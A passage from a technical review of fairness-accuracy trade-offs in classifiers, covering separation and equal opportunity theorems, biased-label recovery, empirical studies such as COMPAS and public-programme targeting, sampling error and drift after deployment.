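Under separation, which requires both groups to have the same TPR and FPR, the most accurate rule is to refuse everybody. With a pooled base rate of 0.35, approvals raise accuracy only if TPR/FPR is more than 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. The evidence in group A is so weak that this ratio can never exceed 1.5 there, and group B must have the same rates even though its evidence is better. Equal opportunity allows the groups' FPRs to differ and keeps most of the accuracy.

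### What each theorem covers

The theorems differ in what they assume, and only some of them concern accuracy.

| Result | Assumes | Excludes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova's identity | Different base rates, and labels that include some true and some false positives | Separation together with equal PPV | Either criterion alone, at any accuracy |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Different base rates and imperfect prediction | Calibration together with equal average scores for positives and for negatives | Equal error rates in decisions based on a calibrated score |
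| Bargh and colleagues; Smola and Smola | Different base rates | Separation together with equal selection rates, if the classifier is informative | Limited prediction when both criteria nearly hold |
| Pleiss and colleagues | A calibrated score and different base rates | More than one equal-error constraint | How much information the remaining constraint costs |
| Menon and Williamson | Known probabilities, with equal selection rates or equal opportunity as the goal | Accuracy beyond the frontier | Full separation, and how close real classifiers come to the frontier |
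| Zhong and Tandon | A known base rate and known distances between positives and negatives in each group | Accuracy above the limit under separation | Whether any classifier reaches the limit, and how much accuracy separation costs |
| Error bound of Smola and Smola | Exact separation and different base rates | An error rate below the bound | How far the actual error is above the bound |
| Pinzón and colleagues | Particular populations, such as one where everyone in one group is more likely positive than not | Better-than-constant accuracy under equal opportunity | How often real populations are like this |

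## Conditions under which the conflict shrinks or disappears

All these theorems take the features and the recorded outcomes as given. A decision-maker who can get better features, or who discovers that the recorded outcomes are wrong, may face a much smaller conflict between accuracy and separation, or none.

### Better prediction

A perfect classifier satisfies separation whatever the base rates are, so better prediction should reduce the loss. The table varies the mean signal of positives in both groups of the running example. The gaps shown are for the most accurate rule.

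| Mean signal of positives | Most accurate rule | Best accuracy under separation | Loss in points | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.753 | 0.723 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.852 | 1.2 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.942 | 0.937 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The loss falls mostly because there are fewer mistakes overall, and separation still increases them by nearly the same proportion. With a mean of 2, the most accurate rule makes 135 mistakes per 1,000 people and separation adds 12, an increase of 9%. With a mean of 3, the most accurate rule makes 58 mistakes per 1,000 and separation adds between 4 and 5, an increase of 8%.

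The improvement also has to occur in both groups. If the mean rises to 3 in group A but stays at 2 in group B, the loss grows from 1.2 points to 5.8, because separation limits A to B's lower ROC curve and the lender can't use the extra information it has about A.

To shrink the gaps, the lender needs features that distinguish good borrowers from defaulters within each group. More training examples are not a substitute for better features. Liu and colleagues found that more examples did not close the gap on census records, and they proved that a score violates separation more strongly as it gets closer to the best possible score.

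### Equal separability

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, trace the conflict to features that describe one group less clearly than the other. In their model, a decision-maker would like to know what is in a "construct space", such as a candidate's true ability, but sees only an "observed space", such as exam scores. The process that turns ability into scores is noisy, and may be noisier for one group. Dutta and colleagues assume that the most accurate rule in the construct space already satisfies equal opportunity, and that the recorded outcomes are correct.

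They measure how well the observed features separate positives from negatives by the Chernoff information. If f₀ is the distribution of the features among negatives and f₁ the distribution among positives, then

C = −min ln Σ f₀(x)^(1−u) · f₁(x)^u

where the sum runs over all values of the features and the minimum is over u between 0 and 1. C is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. For normal signals with standard deviation 1 and means d apart, C = d²/8, which is 0.5 in each group of the running example.

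C also limits error rates. When half of a group is positive, the most accurate cut is where the likelihood ratio is 1, and at that cut FPR and FNR are each at most e^(−C). Moving the cut lowers one of these bounds and raises the other above e^(−C).

The main theorem follows from this. If both groups have the same C, their most accurate rules have the same FNR exponent, and Dutta and colleagues conclude that fairness and accuracy don't conflict. If one group has a lower C, the exponents differ, and equalising them requires moving at least one group away from its most accurate threshold.

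In their example, the exam scores of negatives average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the unprivileged group, while positives average 4 in both. The best pass mark is 2 for the privileged group, where both error rates are 2.3%, and 2.5 for the unprivileged group, where both are 6.7%. To give both groups an FNR of 2.3%, the examiner must lower the unprivileged group's pass mark to 2, which raises its FPR to 15.9% and reduces its accuracy from 0.933 to 0.909.

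If negatives in the unprivileged group also averaged 0, a pass mark of 2 would be the most accurate for everyone. Dutta and colleagues prove that such "ideal" distributions always exist when one group is less separable, and propose measuring accuracy against them instead of the observed data. But the proof holds regardless of why the group is less separable, and many distributions would qualify as ideal. It therefore doesn't show that better exams would produce scores like these, or that the fair rule is more accurate for the people who actually apply.

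The theorem also does not cover the conflict that comes from base rates. The main analysis assumes that half of each group is positive, which Dutta and colleagues note amounts to using balanced accuracy. In the running example, C is 0.5 in both groups, so the theorem implies no conflict, yet requiring separation lowers ordinary accuracy by 1.2 points. An appendix covers unequal base rates, where equally separable groups still get different thresholds.

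Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, object that the analysis "requires strong assumptions regarding data and the classifier" and may not carry over to real problems. Equal base rates are probably the most restrictive of these assumptions. Equal exponents also do not guarantee equal error rates. Suppose half of each group is positive and the only evidence is a test. In one group, 80% of positives and 10% of negatives pass it; in the other, 90% and 20% do. The false positive and false negative rates are swapped between the groups, so C is the same in both, and the most accurate rule in each is to predict positive for everyone who passes and negative for everyone else. This rule would count as fair under the theorem, but the TPR gap and the FPR gap are both 0.10.

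### Collecting more about one group

If one group is harder to predict, the decision-maker can look for features that help with that group. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature increases a group's Chernoff information exactly when it provides information about the outcome that the existing features don't. In their example, equal opportunity lowers the unprivileged group's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. Adding a second exam, on which positives average one point more than negatives, reduces that loss to 1.6 percentage points.

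The gain can be larger under separation. When positives in group B of the running example have a mean signal of 1 instead of 2, separation lowers accuracy by 10.5 points. Suppose the lender finds a second signal for group B that is equally informative and independent of the first among people with the same outcome. Together, the two signals are equivalent to a single signal with a mean of √2 (about 1.41) for positives.

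| Signals for group B | Most accurate rule | Best accuracy under separation | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.828 | 0.723 | 10.5 |
| Two | 0.842 | 0.780 | 6.1 |
| Four | 0.865 | 0.852 | 1.2 |

The second signal raises accuracy by 5.7 points for a lender bound by separation, but by only 1.4 points for one that isn't. Four such signals make B as predictable as A. The remaining 1.2-point loss comes from the base rates. Collecting still more data on B alone would increase that loss, because separation would then limit B to A's lower ROC curve.

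Asking only one group extra questions may be unfair. Dutta and colleagues reply that applicants often want the chance to give more information, as when an interview follows a résumé check, and that a decision-maker can always collect the new feature for everyone. In the example, collecting the second signal for everyone would leave a loss of 7.5 points instead of 6.1, because predictions for A would also improve but separation would prevent the lender from using that improvement. The case for collecting features rests here on a theorem and worked examples, not on trials with real applicants. Real features also tend to overlap, so a second one usually adds less than an independent signal would.

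### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Accuracy on recorded outcomes is the wrong measure if the records undercount one group's actual positives. Suppose an employer has records on 1,000 past workers in each of two groups, A and B. Half of each group were good workers. All of them took a test before they started, and 80% of the good workers and 20% of the poor ones passed. The records for group A are correct, but a biased supervisor marked a random half of the good workers in group B as poor.

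In group B, 400 of the 500 people who passed were good workers, but only 200 were recorded as good. According to these records, the employer would make fewer mistakes by hiring nobody from group B. The table compares this rule with the best rules that satisfy separation and equal opportunity on the recorded outcomes.

| Rule | Hires from A | Hires from B | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
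|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on the records | All who pass | Nobody | 0.775 | 0.650 |
| Separation | 93% of those who pass, 27% of those who fail | All who pass | 0.675 | 0.750 |
| Equal opportunity | All who pass | All who pass | 0.725 | 0.800 |

Requiring separation lowers measured accuracy by 10 points but raises true accuracy by 10 points. Requiring equal opportunity instead yields the rule with the highest true accuracy.

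Equal opportunity succeeds because the supervisor's errors don't distort the TPR. The supervisor recorded some good workers in group B as poor at random, so 80% of those still recorded as good had passed the test, as in group A. The errors do distort the FPR. The 750 people in group B recorded as poor include 250 good workers, and 300 of the 750 had passed. Hiring everyone who passes therefore appears to have an FPR of 40% in group B, when the true figure is 20%. To satisfy separation on the records, the employer has to raise the FPR in group A to 40% by hiring people who failed.

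Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved when this kind of recovery works. In their model, the truly best rule selects the same share of each group and has the same error rate e in both, with errors spread evenly over the people it selects and those it rejects. Let b be group B's share of the population and m the share of its positives that the records mislabel. If mislabelling is the only problem, the most accurate rule with equal TPR on the records is the truly best rule when

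(1 − b)(1 − 2e) + b × [(1 − e)(1 − 2m) − e] > 0

The left side compares the truly best rule with selecting nobody, using the recorded outcomes of the people that rule would select. The first term is the advantage of selecting them in group A, and the second is the advantage in group B, which may be negative. Equal opportunity requires the same TPR in both groups, so accurate records for a large group A can outweigh misleading ones for B. For the invented employer, where b is 0.5 and e is 0.2, recovery works until the supervisor mislabels three quarters of the good workers in B. Beyond that point, the best rule with equal TPR is to hire nobody from either group. If B is at most a quarter of the population and e is below one third, recovery works for any m below 1.

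Imposing separation works under a different kind of bias. If records of good workers in group B are missing at random rather than mislabelled, the TPR and FPR on the remaining records are still correct. The truly best rule then satisfies separation on those records, and Blum and Stangl show that imposing separation recovers that rule under the same kind of condition. Imposing separation generally can't recover the rule when positives are mislabelled.

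An alternative is to give group B's recorded positives more weight, so that both groups have the same weighted share of positives. This works in the model for either bias alone, but can fail when both occur. In one example from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of group B is truly positive. The records mislabel half of these people as negative and also omit two thirds of the true negatives. A quarter of the remaining records are positive, exactly as in group A, so the records appear to need no correction.

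The model's main limitation is that it assumes equal true base rates, which removes the base-rate conflict and makes the best rule on the true data fair from the start. Blum and Stangl defend this assumption for some settings, such as crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. It would be a poor assumption for diabetes.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient when e is the same for everybody. They show that the conditions still suffice when the chance of error varies from person to person, as long as it stays below a limit that is less than one half. For arbitrary data, they prove recovery for a classifier that may decline to decide uncertain cases, if the best such classifier satisfies equal opportunity. Uncertain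 cases can be common; in group A of the running example, a third of people have a probability of being positive between 0.2 and 0.8. Sharma and Deshpande also find that recovery can fail when the bias recurs across rounds of data collection, and warn that such simple models can't represent real historical bias faithfully.

### Simulations and a test on real students

Researchers rarely have both biased and correct labels for the same people, so Wick, Panda and Tristan simulated them in *Unlocking Fairness*. They generated correct labels, corrupted them to disadvantage one group, trained classifiers on the corrupted labels and scored the classifiers against both sets. They measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' selection rates and accuracy by a weighted F1 score, which combines the share of positives found with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

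The fairer classifiers sometimes scored worse than an ordinary one on the corrupted labels, but they scored better on the correct labels, and their lead grew as the researchers corrupted more labels. However, the simulation made the correct labels independent of the group, so equal selection rates were consistent with those labels by design.

In a further experiment, Wick and colleagues added label bias to the COMPAS records, treating recorded reoffending as the truth, but did not first equalise the base rates. Enforcing equal selection rates lowered the score when the added bias was small and raised it only when the bias was large enough. Whether enforcing fairness improves true accuracy therefore depends on how the error in the labels compares with the real difference between the groups.

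Selection bias in the training data caused a different problem. When the data had 20% label bias and too few positives from the protected group, two methods that enforced fairness on it overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. A third method, which enforced equal selection rates on a large unlabelled sample of the whole population, stayed almost perfectly fair. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines these experiments and concludes that reweighting corrected the selection bias but not the label bias. In Blum and Stangl's simpler model, reweighting can correct either, so its success depends on details of the bias that a decision-maker may not know.

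The best evidence from real people comes from a small dataset of 856 school students, which records both their actual results and other people's predictions of those results. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) trained models on the predictions, much as an employer might train one on recruiters' ratings. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the predictions but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the predictions did worse on the actual results, so a developer who had only the predictions would have been inclined to choose the wrong method.

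This supports the claim that a measured loss can be an artefact of biased labels, but doesn't show that it usually is. The predictions were human guesses, which are probably more biased than records of repayment. The benchmark's main fairness measures are also equal selection rates and equal opportunity, not separation. Wick and colleagues add that error rates depend on labels, so biased labels can also make a classifier's TPR and FPR misleading.

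### Telling the cases apart

If the invented employer's records were instead correct, a quarter of group B would be good workers, and the test would pass 80% of them and 40% of the poor ones. Every number in the records would be the same, but the rule that hires nobody from group B would have a true accuracy of 0.775, and separation would lower that accuracy by 10 points.

An analyst can't tell which case applies by comparing the groups' base rates and ROC curves, because mislabelling changes both. It lowers group B's recorded base rate from 0.50 to 0.25 and makes the test look less informative by doubling the apparent FPR. The analyst might conclude that group B has fewer good workers and that the test works poorly for them, when neither is true.

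The employer can settle the choice between the competing rules by scoring them on outcomes that the suspected bias could not have affected. The employer could start with the 300 people in group B who passed the test but whom the supervisor marked as poor. All 300 were poor workers if the records are correct, but 200 were good if the supervisor was biased in the way described. Independent reviewers who assessed 20 of the 300, chosen at random, would find about 13 good workers if the supervisor was biased and none if the records are correct. The same review of group A would show whether the reviewers are simply more generous than the supervisor.

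Often no such outcomes exist. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes two reasons. The recorded outcome may be only a proxy for the real one, such as semester grades, and the proxy may depend on the group. Or the decision-maker may see outcomes only after a positive decision, as when a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. A standard correction weights each observed person by 1 divided by their chance of being selected. A borrower who had a 1% chance of getting a loan then counts as 100 people, so a few such borrowers can determine the result, and people with no chance of a loan never appear in the data.

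A lender could estimate the missing outcomes by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and seeing how many repay, though it would lose money on some of them. Random sampling would not correct for a biased supervisor, whose errors would carry over into the new records. Even complete and correct outcomes would record only what happened to people under existing conditions. A lender could use them to establish that separation lowers accuracy for today's applicants, but not whether earlier unfair treatment caused the difference in base rates.

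## How large the loss is on real data

Researchers who equalise error rates on real data have reported losses ranging from almost nothing to a fifth of a lender's profit, in the credit-score study by Hardt and colleagues. Much of this spread comes from what each study held fixed and what it counted as a loss. Other researchers measured the loss in violent crimes, correct referrals or accuracy, so their figures need converting before anyone can compare them.

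### Pretrial detention in Broward County

In an influential early measurement from 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records ProPublica had collected in Broward County, Florida. They kept 3,377 Black and white defendants who either were arrested for a violent crime within two years of their COMPAS assessment or spent at least two years out of custody without such an arrest. They trained a new risk model on every available feature except race. It ranked held-out defendants slightly better than COMPAS, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.75 against 0.73.

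The researchers fixed the share of defendants detained at 30%, the share to whom COMPAS gives a medium or high score. They split the data at random 100 times, each time fitting the model and the thresholds to 70% of the defendants and measuring the results on the rest. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, a single threshold detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Removing this gap, or the gap in detention rates, had the following effects.

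| Requirement | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal FPR | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Corbett-Davies and colleagues call the detainees in the middle column "low risk", meaning only that their risk is below the single threshold. For every 1,000 defendants, the court would detain 42 such people in place of 42 people with higher risks.

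The 7% is a relative increase in crime, so it looks much larger than the same loss measured as accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of released defendants commit a violent crime under the single threshold. That is 70 of the 700 released, and 7% more is about 5. Since the number of detainees is fixed, the court also detains 5 more harmless people, so it makes 10 more mistakes per 1,000 defendants. Accuracy would fall by one percentage point, close to the 1.2 points in the running example. The drop in accuracy doesn't show whether 5 more violent crimes per 1,000 defendants is a small loss.

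The experiment equalised only FPR. With the same score and the same number of detainees, full separation can't prevent more crime than equal FPR does, and it probably prevents less. Averaging over 100 splits reduces the effect of chance in any one split, but the results are still less certain than they seem because every split reuses the same 3,377 people from one county.

### Public programmes with a fixed number of places

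Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) later reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They examined four programmes that can help only a limited number of people. Three were projects with government agencies. For the fourth, they used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for their classrooms.

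| Programme | Outcome to predict | Base rate | Places | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | 0.12 | 500 | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Violation within a year | 0.43 | 500 | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| School support, El Salvador | Dropping out by the next year | 0.25 | 10,000 | Over-age students and others |
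| Help for classroom fundraising | Missing the funding goal | 0.24 | 1,000 | Richer and poorer schools |

People labelled positive get a place on the programme. Rodolfa and colleagues measured performance by precision (PPV), the share of places that go to people who need them. They measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' TPRs, since a person in need should have the same chance of help in either group. To equalise the TPRs, they used a different threshold for each group while keeping the total number of places the same.

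Before this correction, the TPR in Johnson County was 50% higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the disparity reached 250%. The correction greatly reduced the disparities and changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes.

This is stronger evidence than a random split would give, because the researchers chose thresholds on one cohort and measured the results on a later one, as a real agency would have to. They repeated this for 5 to 10 cohorts per programme. The differences in precision were small in practical terms. None was statistically significant, though that proves little with so few cohorts.

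Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the short lists partly explain why the losses here are smaller than elsewhere. When a programme can help only a few people, nearly everyone close to the cutoff has a high chance of needing help, so equalising TPR replaces one person who is likely to need help with another.

In the running example, each row of the table compares a single probability threshold for everybody with a rule that selects the same number of people but has equal TPRs.

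| Mean signal of positives | Share selected | TPR in A and B, one threshold | Precision, one threshold | Precision, equal TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.841, 0.621 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.073, 0.016 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.072, 0.002 | 0.912 | 0.869 |

When a third of people are selected, equalizing TPR lowers precision by 1.9 points. At the new cutoffs, the chance of being positive is 64% in group A and 31% in group B, so replacing a person at group A's cutoff with one at group B's reduces the expected number of true positives by 0.33. When only 2% are selected, these chances are 99% and 98%, and precision falls by only 0.2 points, even though group A's TPR was more than four times group B's before equalizing.

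A short list doesn't guarantee a small loss. With the less informative signal in the last row, the chances at the cutoffs are 90% and 68%, and precision falls by 4.3 points. The real programmes weren't picking near-certain cases either. In three of them, precision was only about twice the base rate, which in El Salvador meant roughly 50%. So the small losses must also reflect something about these populations, perhaps that the models worked about equally well in each group. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where the features predict much less accurately for one group.

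The fairness target, equal opportunity, was also easier than separation. In the credit-score study, it cost the lender about a third as much.

A ratio of TPRs can be large when the difference is small. El Salvador's programme had 10,000 places for about 75,000 likely dropouts in the state of San Salvador. If half the places went to real dropouts, the average TPR was about 7%, so a large ratio might reflect a gap of only a few percentage points. Any loss would also have been hard to see in plain accuracy. A one-point drop in precision means 100 more misses and 100 more false alarms among about 300,000 students, which lowers accuracy by only 0.07 points.

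A more elaborate method also failed with the fixed list. The researchers trained a model with a constraint that equalises the groups' FNRs, then took its 500 highest scores. The TPRs were no more equal than with an ordinary model, because the constraint had applied at a different threshold from the one set by taking the top 500.

### Comparing methods on equal terms

A reported loss can also be too large because the researchers used a poor method. Many papers claim to improve on the post-processing of Hardt and colleagues. André Cruz and Moritz Hardt tested these claims in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) by training 11,000 models. They used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, each covering 0.6 to 2.3 million people, and a smaller survey of medical care. For each task, they combined four ordinary learning methods with five fairness methods and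 tried 50 settings of every combination.

They identify two errors in earlier comparisons. One is comparing methods that leave different gaps in error rates. Researchers usually apply post-processing until the error rates are exactly equal, while methods that act during training tend to leave some gap. In the running example, a method that only halves the gaps would seem to save three quarters of the loss when compared with exact post-processing, but post-processing that moves each threshold half as far saves just as much.

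The other error is to compare methods that start from different models. If a fairness method uses a powerful model and the post-processing uses a weak one, the fairness method may perform better only because its initial predictions were better. Tomar's audit had a similar problem because it set thresholds to target different measures for different models.

"Unprocessing" removes the difference in starting points. It takes a model trained to be fair and finds the group thresholds that maximise its accuracy, with no limit on the gaps. This shows how accurate the model could be, using the same scores, without the fairness requirement. Cruz and Hardt did this for all 1,000 models on each task and picked the most accurate. They then post-processed that model to meet each limit on the gaps, in steps of 0.01, using one part of the data to set the thresholds and another to test them.

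On every task, the post-processed model matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, within the margin of error. A decision-maker who wants equal error rates can therefore start from the most accurate model and adjust its thresholds. The loss then depends on how informative the scores are in each group, and a more complex fairness method is unlikely to reduce it much.

Fairness methods may still be useful for training. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method, so training with that method had not damaged the scores. Cruz and Hardt note that such methods can use much more computing time than ordinary training, which may explain some of their success.

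The gap in error rates depended heavily on which groups were included. When predicting income for four racial groups, the most accurate model had gaps of up to 0.38. With only Black and white people in the data, the largest gap fell to 0.16. When predicting whether people were employed or had moved home, the largest gap between these two groups was below 0.01 without any correction, so there was practically nothing to equalise. A benchmark with two groups can therefore make the conflict look negligible when a real decision-maker has to deal with more.

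Hardt helped invent post-processing, so he had a stake in the result, but the code and the results for each model are public. The conclusion covers only tabular data, where standard methods probably come close to the true probabilities. Cruz and Hardt found no real case of the failures that Woodworth and colleagues had constructed in theory, but images and text might produce some. Cruz and Hardt left out the COMPAS data because of measurement bias and because some features reveal the outcome. These problems also limit what the Broward County study can establish.

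*Where to Intervene?* (2026) also supports post-processing. It tested fairness methods on synthetic records, which imitate real ones while protecting people's privacy, and found that post-processing reduced the gaps most for a given level of performance. The equalised-odds correction gave consistent results, but a variant designed to preserve calibration was much less reliable.

### Estimates of the best achievable frontier

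Testing existing methods can't rule out a better one that nobody has tried, so some researchers estimate the frontier, the highest accuracy any rule could reach for each permitted gap. Chai and colleagues published one such estimate in 2026, along with a new correction method.

They begin with a lemma about random flipping, which means overriding labels by lottery. If the groups' ROC curves are concave, flipping gives each group an FPR and TPR that lie below its curve. The designer can lower both FPRs by the same amount, keeping the TPRs fixed, until one group reaches its curve. The gaps between the groups in FPR and TPR stay the same, but accuracy rises because there are fewer false positives. So if the score is available, flipping alone is never the most accurate way to reach a given gap. The invented lender, for instance, lost less accuracy once it used the score.

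Chai and colleagues then compared several corrections on COMPAS (6,150 Black and white defendants), Adult and CelebA. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of faces, and the task is to predict whether a face is labeled "attractive". Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the sum of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, which the study does not report separately.

| Dataset and groups | Ordinary model | Random flipping | Group thresholds | Retrained last layer |
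|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 65.6%, 0.39 | 62.3%, 0.10 | 63.6%, 0.02 | 63.9%, 0.01 |
| Adult, sex | 85.2%, 0.21 | 82.1%, 0.11 | 82.1%, 0.03 | 83.5%, 0.03 |
| CelebA, sex | 82.7%, 0.26 | 79.6%, 0.12 | 80.8%, 0.05 | 81.5%, 0.03 |

The last column shows the paper's own method, which retrains only the final layer of a neural network and gives each group its own adjustment, much like a group-specific threshold. It nearly closed the gaps on all three datasets and lost 1.7, 1.7 and 1.1 points of accuracy. Random flipping lost about 3 points each time and still left larger gaps. These are the most direct recent figures for how much accuracy is lost under equalised odds, and they are similar to the losses in the running example.

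The exact values are uncertain. Chai and colleagues averaged only three runs, and the ordinary model's accuracy on COMPAS varied by 1.2 points between them. Another table in their paper lists their method's accuracy on COMPAS as 64.7% with the same remaining gap, which would make the loss 0.9 points instead of 1.7. The method's advantage over group thresholds is about as large as this variation, so it doesn't refute Cruz and Hardt.

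Closing the last of the gap might also lower accuracy substantially. Chai and colleagues derived a formula for the accuracy lost when group thresholds make the gaps exactly zero, assuming that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every subgroup. It gives a loss of 1.3 points on COMPAS, 2.9 on CelebA and 4.4 on Adult. The Adult figure is more than twice the measured loss, partly because the measured rule left a gap of 0.03. The assumption about the scores may also fit the data badly.

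Their estimated frontier is almost flat, meaning that accuracy hardly falls as the permitted gap shrinks to zero. They conclude that equalised odds and accuracy do not inherently conflict. This does not follow, because the frontier may include rates that no rule can reach. They search for the TPRs and TNRs that maximise accuracy, subject to the permitted gap and to limits on overall and within-group accuracy taken from models trained without a fairness requirement. The search does not require the rates to lie on or below an ROC curve.

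The running example makes the problem concrete. The most accurate rule reaches 0.841 in group A and 0.888 in group B. A TPR of 0.764 and an FPR of 0.081 in both groups would give exactly these accuracies:

group A: 0.5 × 0.764 + 0.5 × 0.919 = 0.841

group B: 0.2 × 0.764 + 0.8 × 0.919 = 0.888

The search would therefore find a flat frontier, with no loss under separation. But no rule can reach these rates, because at an FPR of 0.081 the signal allows a TPR of at most 0.726. This flat frontier is a valid upper limit on accuracy, but it can't show that the conflict is absent.

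*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, which Sharma and colleagues released in November 2026, avoids this problem by working with probabilities. It needs only a soft label and a group for each person. If a person's soft label is 0.7, a positive label for them has a 30% chance of being wrong. Averaging these chances across people gives the error rate of any rule without knowing any outcomes. Like Zeng and colleagues, they add a penalty for the gap. They estimate the error and gap that a penalty produces, then raise or lower it, halving the search range each time, until the gap is small enough.

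Sharma and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, on the Adult records and on CIFAR-10H, a set of pictures each labelled by about 50 people. For equal opportunity, the estimated error was lower than that of every competing method, as it should be for an estimate of the best possible rule's error. They have no results for equalised odds because the method covers only equal opportunity and equal selection rates.

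The evidence about people is also limited. No standard fairness dataset includes real soft labels, so the CIFAR-10H test uses categories of pictures, such as animals and artefacts, in place of social groups. On Adult, the soft labels came from an ordinary statistical model. An overconfident model would make the estimated frontier too optimistic. For example, if it gives a probability of 0.9 to people whose true chance is 0.7, the estimated error rate among them is 10%, when the best rule's is 30%.

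### Sampling error

All these estimates depend on error rates measured in samples, and the samples are often smaller than they look. A TPR uses only the positives in one group. If a classifier finds 40 of 50 positives, the measured TPR is 0.80, and its standard error is

√(TPR × (1 − TPR) / n) = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) = 0.057

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so the true TPR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.91. The standard error of the difference between two such groups is √2 times as large, or 0.08. Even if both groups have a true TPR of 0.80, the measured gap will exceed 0.05 about half the time.

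To measure the TPR gap to within 0.05, an analyst needs about 490 positives in each group. In a group with a base rate of 0.05, that means about 9,800 people. The FPR is much easier to measure in such a group because most people are negatives. A sample of 1,000 people has about 950 negatives, which gives an FPR of 0.10 a standard error of about 0.01. An audit of a rare outcome can therefore measure the FPR gap much more precisely than the TPR gap.

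Sampling error also affects the thresholds themselves. Suppose an analyst has 50 positives per group in validation data and sets each group's threshold so that exactly 40 score above it. The measured TPR gap is zero only because the thresholds were chosen on this sample. Among new people, the actual gap will average about 0.06. If the analyst tests the thresholds on another 50 positives per group, the measured gap will average about 0.09.

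Real corrections show the same pattern. When Chai and colleagues used random flipping to aim for a gap of zero, summed gaps of 0.10 to 0.12 remained in the test data. They note that the rates such a correction can achieve differ between training and test data, so someone with only the training data may be unable to reach the solution that looks best on the test data. This mismatch is larger when a network has partly memorised its training examples.

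Rodolfa and colleagues found that small groups suffer most. In Johnson County, they tried choosing the best model separately for each racial group. Hispanic people made up about 11% of each cohort, and the TPR gap between them and white people often remained large. This is probably because the model that looks best in a small group tends to be one that did well there by chance. The county would then overestimate how many Hispanic people in need each place would reach, and reserve too few places for them. A single model for everyone was more reliable. When the researchers resampled the data to increase the Hispanic share, the separate models did as well as the single model once that share passed 20%.

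The measured loss of accuracy is uncertain too. A test set made up of a fifth of the COMPAS data has 1,230 people. If two rules disagree about a tenth of them, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a loss of 1.7 points is less than two standard errors from zero. Larger datasets help, but halving the standard error takes four times as many people. Even in the medical survey that Cruz and Hardt used, with 15,675 people in the test set, the margins of error were wide.

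An experiment can distinguish the loss that separation requires from the loss due to limited data. Jiang and Dobriban divide each dataset into three parts: one to train the model, one to set the thresholds and one to test them. They repeat this 50 times and also compute an "oracle" rule, which sets its thresholds on the test data itself. The oracle can't be used in practice, but the gap between its results and those of the real rule shows how much could be gained by choosing better thresholds for the same model.

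Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study how close a designer with limited data can come to any point on the frontier when a single model serves several groups. They find that estimation error affects the groups' welfare unequally, and work out how many people to sample from each group. An organisation that can afford 1,000 more records is therefore making a choice about fairness when it decides which groups to collect them from, before it trains a model.

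### Changes after deployment

Even thresholds set on a very large sample can stop working when the population changes. In El Salvador, the share of students who did not return the following year ranged from 15% to 29% between 2010 and 2016, so a school system that sets thresholds one year may face a very different base rate the next.

A change in the base rate alone need not affect separation. Suppose the lender in the running example uses the common cut of 1.31, and the base rate in group B rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If positives and negatives still have the same signals, TPR and FPR stay at 0.755 and 0.095 in both groups. The base rates are also closer together, so with the best cuts for the new population, separation lowers accuracy by 0.5 points instead of 1.2.

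Routine recalibration can break separation, though. The lender may express the same rule as thresholds on the probability of repayment, 0.65 for group A and 0.32 for group B. When the base rate in B rises, the lender recalibrates the score, as good practice requires, and everyone in B gets a higher probability. If the lender leaves B's threshold at 0.32, it now corresponds to a signal of 1.04 instead of 1.31. Group B's TPR rises to 0.83 and its FPR to 0.15, which opens gaps of 0.08 and 0.05 between the groups. To preserve separation, the lender has to reset the group thresholds when it recalibrates the score.

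A change in the signal is harder to deal with. If the mean signal of positives in group B falls from 2 to 1.7, the group's TPR at the common cut falls from 0.755 to 0.65. This could happen if a new kind of job leaves good borrowers with patchier records. The FPR doesn't change, so an audit of false positives would miss the problem. The lender needs recent outcomes to detect it, and these arrive late. In the Broward County data, each outcome took up to two years to observe.

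Thresholds that equalize TPRs can keep working on new data for a while. In Johnson County, without a correction, the TPR for white people was 40% to 100% higher than for Black people, depending on the cohort. Thresholds set on one cohort brought the ratio close to one in the next. Rodolfa and colleagues retrained the model and reset the thresholds for every cohort, so their result supports regular updating but doesn't show how long the ratio would stay close to one without it.
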